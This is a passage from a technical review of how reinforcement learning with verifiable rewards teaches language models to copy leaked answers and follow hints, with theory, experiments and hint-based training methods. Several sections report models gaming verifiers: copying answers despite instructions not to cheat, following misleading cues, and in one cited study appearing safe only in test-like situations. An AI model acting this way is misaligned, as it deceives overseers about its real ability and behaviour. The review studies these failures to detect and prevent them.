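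Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version for the penalised optimum. They studied how models trained on rewards learned from human preferences come to agree with users' false beliefs. On a given prompt, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when its responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β), under the starting model, than the other responses do. Applying this to a verifier is a short inference. With rewards of 0 and 1, that average rises linearly with the pass rate, so the behaviour that passes more often becomes more common.

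Their result also gives the size of the change when the penalty is strong. If the model follows hints a fraction p of the time, training changes that fraction by roughly p(1 − p)(c − s)/β. With c = 1 and s = 0.4, the fraction rises by about 0.054/β for a model that starts at 10% and by about 0.006/β for one that starts at 1%. The increase is therefore about nine times larger for the model that already follows hints more often.

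Success rates vary between problems, so the condition can hold for only some of them. Hints that are right 70% of the time are worth following on problems the model solves 20% of the time, but not on those it solves 95% of the time. A model that can recognise difficulty would do best to follow hints only on the hard problems.

A model that checks hints can succeed more often than one that always follows them or always ignores them. A model that could reliably tell whether a hint is right, and reasoned unaided whenever it was wrong, would succeed with probability c + (1 − c)s, where c is the probability that a hint is right and s is the probability that unaided reasoning succeeds. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.4, that is 88%, compared with 80% for always following the hint and 40% for always ignoring it. If every hint is right, checking does no better than always following.

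Because both strategies earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes a relevant older experiment that used a learned reward. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. In training, a second, irrelevant feature, such as the word "review" before the rating, appeared together with the target feature.

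When the target feature and an irrelevant feature always appeared together in training, GPT-2 tended to rely on whichever was easier to detect in its internal representations. Adding prompts that contained only the irrelevant feature corrected this. The model needed no such prompts in the task where the target feature was easiest to detect. In three harder tasks, they had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before the model reliably ignored the irrelevant feature.

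A leaked answer in a fixed place is probably much easier to detect than the solution to a hard problem, and a wrong hint serves as a counterexample. By analogy, a few wrong hints might teach a model to check the hint on easy problems, while hard problems would require many more. The analogy is loose because Cruz and colleagues used a reward model that scored sentiment, with no verifier or reasoning. They also discarded runs in which training failed to reach a good policy on prompts with neither feature.

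### Copying removes the learning signal

Once a model copies the hinted answer nearly every time, training on that prompt almost stops, because GRPO gets a training signal only from groups of responses that contain both successes and failures. By Xia and colleagues' formula, if a model succeeds 99% of the time, a group of eight responses contains both with probability 1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸, or about 8%. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes the same stall on problems a model has already mastered.

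Without the hint, the model in this case would succeed 40% of the time, and 98% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures, so it could still learn from the problem. The leaked answer makes the problem look already mastered.

The few mixed groups that remain do little to restore reasoning. Suppose seven responses copy the answer and the eighth reasons but gets the wrong answer. Each copy gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failed reasoning gets −2.65, so the update makes that line of reasoning less likely. If the eighth response reasons correctly instead, all eight pass and the correct reasoning isn't reinforced. Only a penalty for moving away from the starting model would pull it back towards its original mixture of copying and reasoning.

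Without this signal, the prompt no longer helps improve the model's reasoning, which is consistent with high training reward and flat accuracy without hints. Losing the signal doesn't damage the model's reasoning on the original problem, so a fall in accuracy without hints would need another cause.

### Why real training leaves the optimum

The penalised optimum describes where training would end if it could adjust each response freely. Actual training takes small steps based on sampled responses, and those steps can change the odds between accepted responses even on a single prompt. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show why this happens in GRPO without a penalty. A more common solution is sampled more often, so it receives more of the total reinforcement and becomes even more common. A solution used 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of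 eight responses. As its probability falls further, it practically never appears, so it can't recover.

This effect can favour either reasoning or copying. In the worked example, correct reasoning starts at 36% of responses and copying at 10%, so reasoning has the advantage if all the correct reasoning follows one method. If it is spread evenly over ten methods, each accounts for 3.6% of responses, and copying is the most common single way to pass. Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism with a toy model that had three correct outputs. When the outputs started out equally likely, which one took over was random.

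A larger departure comes from the fact that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its responses to others. Li and colleagues studied this with an equation that splits the change in a response's probability into contributions from each training prompt:

rate of change of log π(y | x) = (1/N) × sum over prompts x′ of Cov[r(x′, y′), K(x, y; x′, y′)]

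N is the number of prompts, and y′ is a possible response to prompt x′. K measures how much an update that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. The covariance is positive when accepted responses on x′ overlap with y more than rejected ones do. One term in the sum comes from x itself, and the rest come from other prompts. If every prompt had separate parameters, the terms from other prompts would be zero.

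The equation has a simple consequence for an answer that some prompts accept and others reject. If the model's pass rate is V, an accepted answer earns 1 − V more than average and a rejected one earns V less. If a fraction u of the prompts accept the answer, and all the prompts influence each other equally, the net push is proportional to

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The answer becomes more likely while u is greater than V. Since V rises during training, the same answer can gain probability early and lose it later. In a real model, the prompts don't count equally, and the outcome depends on how much of the answer's probability lies on prompts where it is accepted, weighted by each prompt's influence.

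### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues tested this on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible response. It learned to multiply pairs of digits from 2 to 9, and it answered each of the 64 prompts with one of 100 two-digit strings. On every prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. In one condition each prompt had a different wrong string, and in another all 64 shared the same one. The verifier therefore made the same number of errors in both.

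The hack fraction is the probability that a rewarded response is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning and would have stayed there under the penalised optimum. Instead, it fell to 0.025 after training when only one prompt accepted each wrong string, and rose to 0.160 when all the prompts accepted the same wrong string. True accuracy rose from 44% to 97% in the first case and to 84% in the second.

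The rise to 0.160 is weak evidence by itself. It is an average over ten runs that ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and the median run finished below the starting value. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made a large difference. These are the average changes in the hack fraction from its starting value:

| Learning rate | Wrong string accepted on one prompt | Same wrong string accepted on all |
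|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The shared wrong string did better than the isolated ones at every rate in the table, but whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the step size. The shared string's final verifier reward was nearly perfect at all four rates, so a developer watching only the reward couldn't have told these outcomes apart.

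To confirm that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained the copies separately. The difference between shared and isolated strings almost disappeared. Even when all prompts accepted the same wrong string, the hack fraction fell by 0.09. The original difference also appeared under GRPO with sampled groups of eight, where the hack fraction fell by 0.10 for isolated strings and rose by 0.66 for the shared one.

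A penalty did move the model back towards its starting mixture, as the theory predicts, but this helps only when training would otherwise have led to a worse mixture. With isolated wrong strings, a penalty of β = 0.3 cancelled the fall in hacking and lowered true accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Applying these findings to hints requires an inference, because the leak in this experiment is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, whereas a copied hint usually gives a right answer without the reasoning. Copied answers also differ from prompt to prompt, although the procedure for copying them, such as reading off the number after "Problem ID", stays the same. Li and colleagues note that the overlap between prompts depends on how the model computes a response, not on whether the strings match, so a copying procedure could plausibly spread in the same way. The fraction u would then equal c, the share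 of prompts on which copying works. Copying would become more common while c was above the model's current pass rate, and less common once the pass rate exceeded c.

Copying may displace reasoning less easily in a language model than it did in this experiment. In the multiplication task, learning one product did little to help with another. But a method such as factorising an equation works on many problems, so each success with it could reinforce its use on others. Whether the model learns to copy or to reason would then depend on which transfers better between training prompts. The experiment was too simple to measure this.

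### What hint training does to unhinted answers

Shared parameters also mean that training on hinted prompts can change a model's answers when there is no hint. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, their before-and-after identity from the previous section is

final hint response = A + B − C

Here A is the log-odds shift before training, and B and C are the changes that training causes on the hinted and unhinted prompts.

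If every response that gives the hinted answer earns a reward R, the penalised optimum adds the same amount, B = R/β, for every question and every source of hints, whether expert or random. RLVR meets this condition when all the hints are correct, because a response then passes the verifier exactly when it gives the hinted answer.

A calibrated model would weigh a hint by how reliable its source is. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability q and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should raise the log-odds of the hinted answer by log(3q/(1 − q)). That is 0 for a source that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, and 3.3 for one right 90% of the time.

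Guo and colleagues tested the effect of equal rewards in a small transformer trained on 800 artificial questions. Each question represented a random process with four steps and four possible answers, and a hint named one answer and the hint's source. In the first phase, the model learned how reliable each source was. In the main version, the weak source was no better than chance, so its hints should not have changed the log-odds of the hinted answer. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, so its hints should have raised the log-odds by 1. In the second phase, the model earned a reward of 1 for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint. With β = 0.6, the optimal update to the log-odds was 1.67 for both sources.

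After 5,000 updates, the model responded substantially to the weak source, although that source's hints still carried no information. It responded more strongly to the other source, because A had started higher for that source. The model's answers to unhinted prompts also drifted, although the second phase contained no such prompts. This drift made the two sources look more alike than they were. Across questions and answers that stayed between 10% and 90% likely without a hint, the responses to the two sources had a correlation of 0.80. Adding C back to remove the shared drift reduced the correlation to 0.32.

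The result of that last comparison depends on which answers are included. When Guo and colleagues included answers that were impossible under the original process, adding C back raised the correlation instead. They also chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its curves resembled those they had measured in real language models, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence. They present reward training as a possible explanation for hint following in those models but say the experiment doesn't establish it as the cause.

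### Ordinary training without hints

The theory is least informative about ordinary RLVR, where training prompts contain no hints. The penalised optimum is defined separately for each prompt, and it leaves the model unchanged on any prompt not used in training. If training worked that way, the model would respond to hinted prompts exactly as it did before training.

Even then, its measured hint response could change. Suppose, before training, a wrong hint raises the log-odds of the answer it gives by 2, and training on the original problem lowers the log-odds of that answer by 1.5, so C is −1.5. If nothing changes on the hinted prompt, B is 0 and the hint response rises to 3.5. If the improvement carries over fully, B is −1.5 and the response stays at 2. If B is −1, the response rises to 2.5, even though the model now gives the wrong hinted answer less often than before. A larger hint response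 after ordinary RLVR could therefore result only from better reasoning carrying over incompletely to prompts with hints.

Training with a sound verifier is unlikely to directly push a model to follow wrong hints. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies biases already in the reward but doesn't create them, and that a verifier that rewards agreement over correctness is badly specified. Their argument covers the prompts used in training, so it doesn't settle how a model trained only on problems without user suggestions will respond when a user makes one.

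Training on ordinary mathematics problems could, as a side effect, make a model either less or more likely to follow hints. Practice at checking intermediate steps might help it notice that a suggested answer is wrong. But the text of these problems is nearly always true and relevant, so training also rewards the model for relying on the prompt and gives it little practice in doubting it. Which effect is larger depends on how much the updates for ordinary reasoning overlap with the computations the model uses to follow a hint. Li and colleagues propose using per-prompt gradients to measure a similar overlap in real language models, but have so far measured it only in their multiplication model.

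## Experiments that train models on prompts with leaked answers

Several groups have deliberately put the correct answer into training prompts and compared the model with one trained on clean prompts. The two training runs differ only in the leak, so a difference in how often the models copy is good evidence that the leak caused it. In all the published comparisons, models trained with leaks learned to copy the answer. The effect on their ability to solve problems unaided is less clear.

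### Answers disguised as problem numbers

Wang and colleagues used 24,379 problems from Big-Math-Verified, a collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers. In the leaked version, the correct answer replaced the problem number, as in the bookshelf example. The prompt also included an instruction to solve the question independently, without cheating, but the verifier checked only the final answer, so ignoring that instruction carried no penalty. The models were a 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

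Wang and colleagues trained mainly with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They sampled five responses per prompt, so if one response copies the answer and the other four fail, the copy gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −0.25. A run with GRPO showed the same pattern of copying.

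These are the accuracies of the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent:

| Training prompts | Tested with correct number | Tested with no number | Tested with wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 75.2 | 19.6 | 1.3 |
| Clean | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.1 |

The model trained with leaks could solve about a fifth of the problems unaided but solved almost none when the prompt contained a wrong number, so it still had some ability to reason and didn't use it. Removing the correct number from the prompt lowered its count of correct answers by 74%, and replacing it with a wrong one lowered the count by 98%. The replacement test therefore detects much more copying in this model than the removal test does.

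When the prompt contained no number, the model trained with leaks was 8 points less accurate than the one trained on clean prompts. If both accuracies were measured on all 1,498 problems that Wang and colleagues held out, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. The gap is therefore probably not due to the choice of problems, but another pair of training runs might produce a larger or smaller gap.

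Without the starting model's accuracy, we can't tell from this gap whether the leaks damaged the model's reasoning or only stopped it from improving. Theory predicts that they would only stop it from improving, because copying removes most of the training signal.

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 896 programming exercises from the APPS dataset. A whole program is too long to disguise as a problem number, so they openly included a working solution in the prompt. They instructed the model not to use the solution, and to admit to cheating if it did. The reward depended only on whether the program passed its tests. The 3-billion-parameter model was already copying the solution at the earliest checkpoint they examined.

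In one exercise, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write a program that finds the next larger number with the same digits. When the prompt contained an incorrect solution, the model's plan still described the right task, but its program was for a different exercise, about numbers that describe their own digits. The model had presumably copied that program from the prompt.

### How quickly copying takes over

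Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, repeated both experiments with Qwen2.5-3B and also tested the model partway through training. The replication isn't fully independent, because the first author of the original paper is also an author of this one. They counted a success as genuine only if the model solved the problem both with a correct hint and with a wrong one. Here are their results, in per cent:

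| Task and checkpoint | Correct with a correct hint | Correct with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, leaked, step 10 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics, leaked, end of training | 67.9 | 5.7 |
| Mathematics, clean training | – | 48.4 |
| Programming, leaked, step 20 | 49.5 | 19.6 |
| Programming, leaked, end of training | 81.9 | 16.2 |
| Programming, clean training | – | 36.5 |

The clean model scored higher here than in the original experiment, probably because the test was easier. It used only problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved at least once in four attempts, which left 440 in mathematics and 271 in programming.

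At step 10 of the mathematics run, the model still succeeded with a wrong hint in about 73% of the cases where it succeeded with a correct one. By the end of the run, this had fallen to 8%. Most of the drop happened between steps 10 and 20, since Wang, Pham and colleagues classed 92% of successful responses as hacking by step 20.

The number of responses in each update helps explain this speed. In the original mathematics experiment, each update used 1,024 prompts with five responses each, or 5,120 responses. If the model copied the leaked answer in only one response in a thousand, it would still do so about five times per update. On a hard problem, the response with the copied answer might be the only one of the five to earn the reward.

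In mathematics, the model could solve a problem despite a wrong number in the prompt at step 10, but it later lost this ability. Its reasoning ability may not have declined, because a model that always copies the number in the prompt will fail this test however well it can reason. In programming, the fall from 19.6% to 16.2% is about one standard error and could be chance. Clean training reached 36.5%, so the leak hurt programming performance mainly by preventing that improvement.

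Some of the drop in mathematics accuracy was avoidable. Wang, Pham and colleagues sampled correct answers from the step-10 checkpoint, removed those that looked like copying, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The share of problems solved with both hints rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, still well below the clean model's 48.4%.

### A repeat with GRPO

Zhang and colleagues took the same approach with Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using GRPO as the main algorithm. They again leaked the answer by using it as the problem's number, and trained a clean control on the same task. They trained on 20,194 problems from Big-Math-Verified and kept 5,799 for testing. Training made four passes through the problems, which is only about 80 updates at 1,024 prompts per update.

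For Qwen2.5-3B, reward rose well above that of the clean run, and the model then failed when the number was missing or misleading. This matches the original result, though the algorithm and data split were different. A programming version of the experiment used 400 training problems from CRUXEval, a benchmark on understanding and executing short programs, with the answer at the start of the prompt. Reward in that run also overtook that of the clean run.

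Zhang and colleagues interpret the failures as a loss of reasoning ability, but one of their examples suggests that in some cases the model reasons correctly and then abandons its answer. The task was to find how many of 93 pupils took only mathematics, given that 70 took mathematics, 54 took a foreign language and every pupil took at least one of the two. With no hint in the prompt, the model correctly worked out that 31 pupils took both and 39 took only mathematics. It then referred to the answer options that such problems usually provide, although this one had none, and changed its answer to 28.

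The model had done the reasoning and then overridden it with an invented hint. If many of its failures were like this, its lower accuracy without hints would partly reflect a habit of looking for an answer elsewhere, and its mathematical ability could be largely intact. A single example can't show how common this was. Counting responses that reach the correct answer and then abandon it would help to distinguish this habit from a loss of mathematical ability.

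### When only the hinted answer earns the reward

In the experiments with leaked correct answers, copying and sound reasoning earn the same reward. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) rewarded the two differently in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 4,210 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In 90% of the prompts, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and only that answer earned the reward. The other 10% had no cue and rewarded the correct answer.

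The seven kinds of cue included a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, a black square next to one option and code that checked for a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues counted the model as influenced only if it gave the cued answer and then, when they moved the cue to another option, switched to that option. A model that ignored the cues would rarely do both by chance. On average across five of the seven kinds, cues influenced 10% of answers before training and over 99% after.

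The habit also spread to cues that were not rewarded in training. In another run, Turpin and colleagues left three kinds of cue out of the reinforcement learning: the checking code, a message about unauthorised access to the answer, and a worked example that gave the question a wrong answer. These cues still influenced 69% of answers after training. The 10% starting average covers these three kinds and two others, so most of the 69% must come from training. However, all seven cues point to one option in a multiple-choice question, so the habit spread only between ways of indicating an answer, not to a new kind of task.

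Training a model to resist cues before reinforcement learning gave no lasting protection. Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model to reason the same way with and without a cue, which lowered the cues' average influence from 10% to 2.5%. After reinforcement learning, it rose to about 99%. Training another version to admit when a cue had influenced it didn't stop it from following cues either.

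Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 73% in the starting model to about 65% after training. There was no control trained for equally long on clean prompts at the same learning rate, so it's unclear how much of this loss came from learning to follow cues and how much came from the training settings. The learning rate was ten times higher than in the leaked-answer experiments in mathematics, and Turpin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning made the model's writing less natural in every version.

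These rates are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for RLVR with a sound verifier, because on prompts with a cue, training always rewarded following the cue and never rewarded the correct answer. By contrast, a model given a leaked correct answer can earn the full reward without using the leak.

### Loopholes that are not leaked answers

A model can also use its context to tell when a behaviour will be rewarded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this kind of exploitation with four training games. In the game on context-conditional compliance, the shortcut was to appear safe only in situations that resembled a test. The shortcuts in the other three were to copy text to raise an automatic score, to claim too often that answers were correct, and to alter an exposed score field in the environment.

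Models often learned these shortcuts without being told to look for them. In some cases, their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Exploiting a loophole apparently reduced measured ability in the leaked-answer experiments, but it doesn't always do so, and a developer who checks only for falling accuracy could miss it.

The shortcuts carried over to other settings only in limited ways. Other models also learned them through supervised fine-tuning on a shortcut-taking model's outputs. In several cases, a shortcut learned through reinforcement learning was harder to remove than the same shortcut learned by imitation. OLMo 3 learned from the solutions of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it could have picked up any shortcuts those models used by imitation, before its own reinforcement learning began.

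### Rarer and less reliable leaks

Real training data seldom contains the answer to every problem in the same place. Wang and colleagues partly accounted for this with a run in which only about 25% of the problems had leaked answers. These problems all came from the olympiad portion of the dataset, to imitate a training set with one flawed source. Qwen2.5-3B started copying the leaked answers at about step 25. If the batches were the same size as in the main experiment, the model had by then trained on the equivalent of one pass through the data, including about 6,400 prompts with leaked answers.

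The model learned to copy the answer when the prompt contained one, even though three quarters of its training problems had no leaked answer and still required it to reason. Training on those problems still rewarded unaided reasoning, so a model trained on such a mixture might get better at both reasoning and copying.

Fewer prompts in this run leaked the answer, but a number in front of a problem was still always the right answer. Putting the leak in olympiad problems also favoured copying, because those problems are probably harder than average and copying helps most where reasoning usually fails. Following one of Turpin and colleagues' cues also always earned the reward.

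In theory, training could teach a model to copy leaked answers even if some are wrong, as long as they are right more often than the model's own reasoning. The clean version of Qwen2.5-3B solved 27.6% of the test problems even after training. For such a model, copying numbers that were right half the time would earn nearly twice as much reward as reasoning. An experiment that put wrong numbers in front of some training problems could test this prediction and show whether the model learns to check the number or to ignore it.

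The models in these experiments had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model would solve more of the same problems unaided, so it would gain less from copying leaked answers. However, developers have reason to train a strong model on problems it often fails, because problems it always solves provide no training signal. On the harder problems, a leaked answer could help a strong model as much as it helped Qwen2.5-3B.

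A loophole must also be easy enough for a model to find. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a failed attempt to produce reward hacking in coding tasks by training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters directly with reinforcement learning. Both were larger than most of the models that learned to copy leaked answers. Copying a number from the start of a prompt is a very simple shortcut, while exploiting a coding environment may take several steps that a model rarely tries by chance.

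Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained each model with leaks until its reward exceeded that of the clean model. This is a sensible way to obtain models that copy, but it can't show what share of training runs of a fixed length would produce such a model.

### What clean training did to hint use

The clean runs are small tests of ordinary RLVR, and the one with published accuracies shows no sign that training taught the model to copy answers. After clean training, putting a correct number in front of the problem did not raise Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, and a wrong number lowered it by only half a point. If training on mathematics problems made a model generally prone to taking answers from its prompt, the wrong number should have lowered accuracy more.

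But a bare number is a weak hint for a model that has never been rewarded for using one. The starting model may also have ignored it, in which case the test had little chance of detecting a change. The clean model might respond differently to a professor's opinion or a user's suggestion, which give it a reason to believe the answer. A better test would give several kinds of hint to both the starting model and the clean model.

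The experiments with leaked answers show that RLVR can teach a model to copy, sometimes within 20 updates and against an explicit instruction. Testing whether ordinary RLVR does so requires comparing models whose developers planted no hints. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four such pairs, in which the version trained with reinforcement learning exploited loopholes between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor.

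## Training with partial solutions as temporary help

Trainers add hints mainly to help models learn from hard problems. A model may fail every attempt at such a problem throughout training, which gives GRPO no learning signal from it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by training three models on 15,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, or about four passes through the data. Without hints, Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct answer to 40.2% of the problems. The figure was 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

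Getting a correct response by sampling more takes a lot of compute when success is rare. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, compare two ways of using the same number of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including a success. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, four attempts without the hint and four with it have a 76% chance.

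A hint can also help too much, as a fully leaked answer does. A group is most likely to provide a signal when the success rate is 50%, so Liao and colleagues conclude that the best hint changes as the model's ability improves.

### How the methods give and withdraw help

In SAGE, a method by Liao and colleagues, the model writes its own hints. It first attempts each problem several times without help. If any response is correct, training proceeds as usual. If they all fail, the model reads a reference solution, writes a short plan from it, and tries again with the plan, but not the solution, in the prompt. If those attempts also fail, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level. The plan stays in the prompt during the update, so the model learns to solve the problem with the plan present. The model writes new plans throughout training. In a test on very hard problems, writing new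 plans gave an average accuracy 2.0 points higher than rotating through ten plans written before training.

Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a separate model to write the hints. It also uses hints only when every response to a problem fails. The hint writer reads a failed response and the reference solution, then proposes four hints. The model being trained tries the problem eight times with each hint, and the update uses the responses to the best-scoring one. The hint writer gets a higher reward when a hint produces both successes and failures, and when the correct responses rely little on the hint.

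Phan and colleagues' method, RGPO, trains the model on successful hinted responses with the hint removed from the prompt. It starts with one pass through the data without hints. On each later pass, the hint grows by one piece of the reference solution if the model has just failed the problem, and shrinks by one piece if the model has just solved it unaided. In a three-pass run, the hint can be half the solution on the second pass and all of it on the third. The model answers each problem four times without the hint and four times with it. If a hinted response gets a higher reward than every unhinted one, training makes that response more likely on the original prompt. With four unhinted attempts, the hint tends to shrink once the model's unaided success rate on the problem exceeds about 16%.

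Other methods gradually remove the help over the whole run. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) start by putting two solved examples of other problems before half the training problems, and lower that share steadily to zero by the last step. The examples show how to approach a problem but can't contain the answer to the one being trained on.

Backward hint annealing, which Xie, Lin and Yang (2026) describe in *Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR*, gives the model the opening of a correct solution as a hint and trains it to write the rest. The hint gets shorter as the model succeeds more often, and problems with longer solutions keep their hints for longer. The method also withholds the hint at random from a fixed share of problems throughout training.

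### A score for reliance on a hint

Xia and colleagues define the reliance of a response as

ρ(response) = log P(response | problem + hint) − log P(response | problem)

The score is zero if the response is equally likely with and without the hint. A score of 3 means the response is about 20 times as likely with the hint. The reliance ρ for a problem and hint is the average score of the correct responses that the model writes with the hint.

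This average limits how bad the model can be without the hint. Let p_h be its success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. The probability of any particular correct response is the success rate times the probability of that response given success:

P(response | problem + hint) = p_h × P(response | problem + hint, correct)

P(response | problem) = p × P(response | problem, correct)

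Dividing the first line by the second, taking logarithms and averaging over correct hinted responses gives

ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL

Here KL is the divergence between the correct solutions the model writes with the hint and those it writes without it. It is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h/p), and rearranging gives

p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

With p_h = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the model must succeed at least 49% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 3 instead, that minimum falls to 4%.

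The inequality describes the current model and doesn't imply that training on the hinted responses will raise p, although Xia and colleagues present it as a guarantee of transfer. A trainer could also estimate p more directly by running the problem without the hint.

Reliance is necessarily high on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time unaided and 50% of the time with a hint, ρ is at least log 50, or 3.9. This minimum is the same whether the hint names a method or gives the answer. For two hints with the same success rate, ρ can differ only through the KL term, which is lower when the hinted solutions look more like the ones the model writes when it succeeds alone.

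Phan and colleagues prove a result that shows why this term matters, and theirs does cover an update. Suppose training makes a fixed set of correct responses more likely on the original prompt. Then

log(p after / p before) ≥ L − D

L is the rise in the average log-probability of those responses, and D is the divergence between them and the model's own successful responses before the update. If the responses are the correct ones the model wrote with a hint, D is the KL term in the reliance score. With L = 2 and D = 1.5, the success rate must rise by a factor of at least 1.6. With D = 3, the result doesn't guarantee any increase. This supports choosing hints that lead to solutions similar to those the model already writes, at least for methods that train on the original prompt. HiLL keeps the hint in the prompt, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

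In practice, HiLL divides each response's reliance by its length so that long responses aren't penalized for their length alone. The bound does not hold for this per-token score. Suppose a 500-token solution copies its final number from the hint, and the model would have written that number only once in 1,000 times without the hint. If the other tokens are equally likely with or without it, the full reliance is 6.9, and the bound with p_h = 0.8 guarantees a success rate of only 0.08% without the hint. The per-token score is 0.014, and at HiLL's usual setting the hint would keep about 95% of its reward. The score could therefore miss a copied answer in a long solution, so HiLL depends on a separate rule that rejects hints containing the answer or key calculations.

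### Accuracy after the hints are gone

All of these methods aim to improve accuracy without hints, and most of the published tests measure only that. Xia and colleagues report these averages, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks and on two benchmarks of science and general knowledge:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
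|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL, reliance ignored | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

Both SAGE and HiLL beat GRPO without hints, so training on some hinted prompts didn't lower these models' accuracy when the hints were gone. Adding hints doesn't always help, though. Scaf-GRPO, which took its hints from the stronger model GPT-5.2, was slightly worse than GRPO on mathematics for both models.

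The two versions of HiLL differ only in how they reward the hint writer, so comparing them is the most informative test of reliance. Rewarding low reliance raised mathematics scores by 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Differences this small could partly be due to chance variation between training runs. Reliance rose steadily during training when the hint writer's reward did not account for it, and stayed low when it did.

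The gains over GRPO come from a less controlled comparison. Xia and colleagues took the scores for GRPO, Scaf-GRPO and SAGE from earlier experiments by Liao and colleagues. Every method had 500 training steps, but a HiLL step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen. GRPO might have closed some of the gap with the same computing time, for example by sampling more responses to hard problems.

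Training with solved examples that were gradually removed also helped, though the gains varied widely. Agashe and colleagues tested two models on five kinds of puzzle. In all ten cases, models trained this way were more accurate than after plain GRPO, even when tested without examples. The gain was 22.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B on sorting words and 1.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B on spelling words backwards, where GRPO had already reached 95.7%. A model learning Q, a rarely used programming language, solved 26.3% of its test problems after training with examples and 5.0% after plain GRPO. With RLOO in place of GRPO, however, training with examples lowered accuracy on two of the five puzzles. On one of them, a matrix puzzle, accuracy was 8.7% after training without examples and 1.7% after training with them.

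Xie and colleagues measured both single attempts and the chance of at least one success in 2,048 attempts. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on three years of the AIME, in per cent:

| Training | One attempt, 2024 / 2025 / 2026 | 2,048 attempts, 2024 / 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 / 3.0 / 1.8 | 76.7 / 63.3 / 70.0 |
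| DAPO without hints | 11.4 / 7.3 / 5.8 | 66.7 / 66.7 / 63.3 |
| Backward hint annealing | 13.2 / 8.9 / 7.4 | 70.0 / 73.3 / 73.3 |

Each exam has 30 problems, so the gains over DAPO at 2,048 attempts are one, two and three problems. They suggest that hints can help a model stay able to solve a wider range of problems, which ordinary RLVR can narrow. But Llama-3.2-1B still solved far fewer problems after training with the method than before (23.3% against 70.0% on the 2026 exam), though more than after DAPO.

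### Correct, absent and shuffled solutions

A test without hints can't show how a model reacts when a prompt does contain one. Phan and colleagues came closer to the three-condition design by testing models with a correct worked solution, with none and with a shuffled one. They compared RGPO with training that always included the full solution. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | Correct solution | No solution | Shuffled solution |
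|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution always present | 95.2 | 33.6 | 20.4 |
| RGPO | 93.8 | 38.4 | 25.5 |

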